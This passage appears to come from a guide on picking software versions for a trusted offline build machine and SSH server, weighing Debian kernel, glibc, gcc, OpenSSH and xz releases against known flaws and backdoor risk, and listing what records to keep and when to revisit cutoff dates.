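Suppose the keepers need an offline build machine and a server from which staff fetch the finished software over SSH, the standard system for remote logins. Both machines have ordinary PC processors. The table lists original release dates, and Debian packaged some of these releases later.

| Component | In Debian 11 | In Debian 12 | In Debian 13 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
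| Kernel | 5.10, December 2020 | 6.1, December 2022 | 6.12, November 2024 | 6.12 with current fixes, on the server |
| C library (glibc) | 2.31, February 2020 | 2.36, August 2022 | 2.41, January 2025 | 2.41 with current fixes, on the server |
| Compiler (gcc) | 10.2, July 2020 | 12.2, August 2022 | 14.2, August 2024 | 10.2, on the build machine |
| SSH server (OpenSSH) | 8.4, September 2020 | 9.2, February 2023 | 10.0, April 2025 | 10.0 with current fixes, on the server |
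| xz | 5.2.5, March 2020 | 5.4.1, January 2023 | 5.8.1, April 2025 | 5.2.5 with fixes on the build machine, 5.8.1 with fixes on the server |

**Kernel.** All three versions are recent enough to have the main flaws of 2026. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, lists Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and a fault in how the kernel handles exiting programs. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes another flaw that is older than every candidate. The server therefore needs a version that still gets fixes, which rules out 5.10. Version 6.12 will get fixes for a year longer than 6.1, and its features date from before coding agents were in wide use. Version 6.18 would add a year of new code but no extra support, since support for both ends on the same date. The evidence for 6.12 is Debian's signed index and, if the keepers can get one, a matching rebuild. The build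 machine can keep 5.10 because it is offline.

**C library.** The archive uses glibc 2.41, which came out a month before Claude Code, because the server needs Debian 13's SSH package and programs built for a newer glibc often won't run with an older one. Version 2.41 already fixes Looney Tunables, a 2023 flaw that gave ordinary users full control, and a serious 2024 error in converting text between character sets. An older version would otherwise be attractive, since almost every program on the server loads glibc and a backdoor there would be especially damaging. The keepers need a matching rebuild of the 2.41 package before they accept it.

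**Compiler.** The build machine is offline, so the oldest of the three is the best choice. gcc 10.2 has a well-known flaw that weakens a protection against memory errors in the programs it compiles, but only for 64-bit ARM processors. The evidence for the compiler's age is a Debian disc from 2021, and the binary also has to pass Wheeler's test. Matching Debian 13's binaries requires gcc 14.2, which the keepers can build from source with the old compiler.

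**SSH server.** Strangers may be able to reach this program before they log in, so fixes matter most here. In 2024, researchers announced regreSSHion, a flaw in OpenSSH versions 8.5 to 9.7 that could give a stranger full control of a Linux server. Version 8.4 doesn't have the flaw, but Debian's regular long-term support for that release ended in August 2026. Debian repaired its 9.2 package, which makes 9.2 a reasonable second choice. Version 10.0 has longer support and a public record of rebuilds, and it no longer needs the system library through which the xz backdoor reached sshd. Its main drawback is that it came out two months after Claude Code, so the keepers might read the changes since version 9.9, from September 2024.

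The build machine can use xz 5.2.5 because it only has to unpack files. Debian last updated that package on 21 July 2026, according to its status page for xz-utils, so the keepers would have to apply the September fixes themselves. The server needs 5.8.1 because Debian 13's other programs expect it. That version includes some of Jia Tan's work, but Collin had reviewed that work by then. The three security issues that were open in Debian 12 on 4 December were also open in Debian 13, and the keepers need to find out whether they affect 5.2.5 before sealing it.

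The flaws named here are only the best known. On the day they seal the archive, the keepers have to check the full public list of known flaws for each package.

### When to reopen a date

Nobody can reconsider a date years later without knowing why someone chose it. For each component, a useful record gives:

- the version, its hashes and the proof of its capture date
- separate cutoff dates for source and binaries
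- the rebuild results, with a description of each builder
- every added fix, with its author and the people who read it
- the known flaws that the keepers accepted, and why
- the other versions they considered

The keepers should store a printed copy as well, since they may need the record before they have a computer they trust.

When a backdoor is found, the keepers need to reconsider the cutoff dates for the affected program and for every binary built on a machine where that program was installed. If the backdoor stayed hidden longer than any earlier one, their estimate of latency was also too low, which gives them reason to review the whole base layer.

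If a contributor turns out to be malicious, the keepers have to reconsider the cutoff date of every project that person worked on. If the affected machine is offline, they may be able to wait for a review like Collin's. They also have to check the backports, because the same person may have written or approved one.

When researchers find collisions for a hash function, the keepers need to compute new hashes with a stronger function. If attackers can match an existing hash, the keepers also have to compare the offline copies byte by byte.

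A failed rebuild is the event most likely to have an innocent cause, and the keepers need not reconsider a package's cutoff date if a rebuild matched the archived binary when they sealed it. If no rebuild ever matched and nobody can explain the difference, they should replace the binary with a new build.
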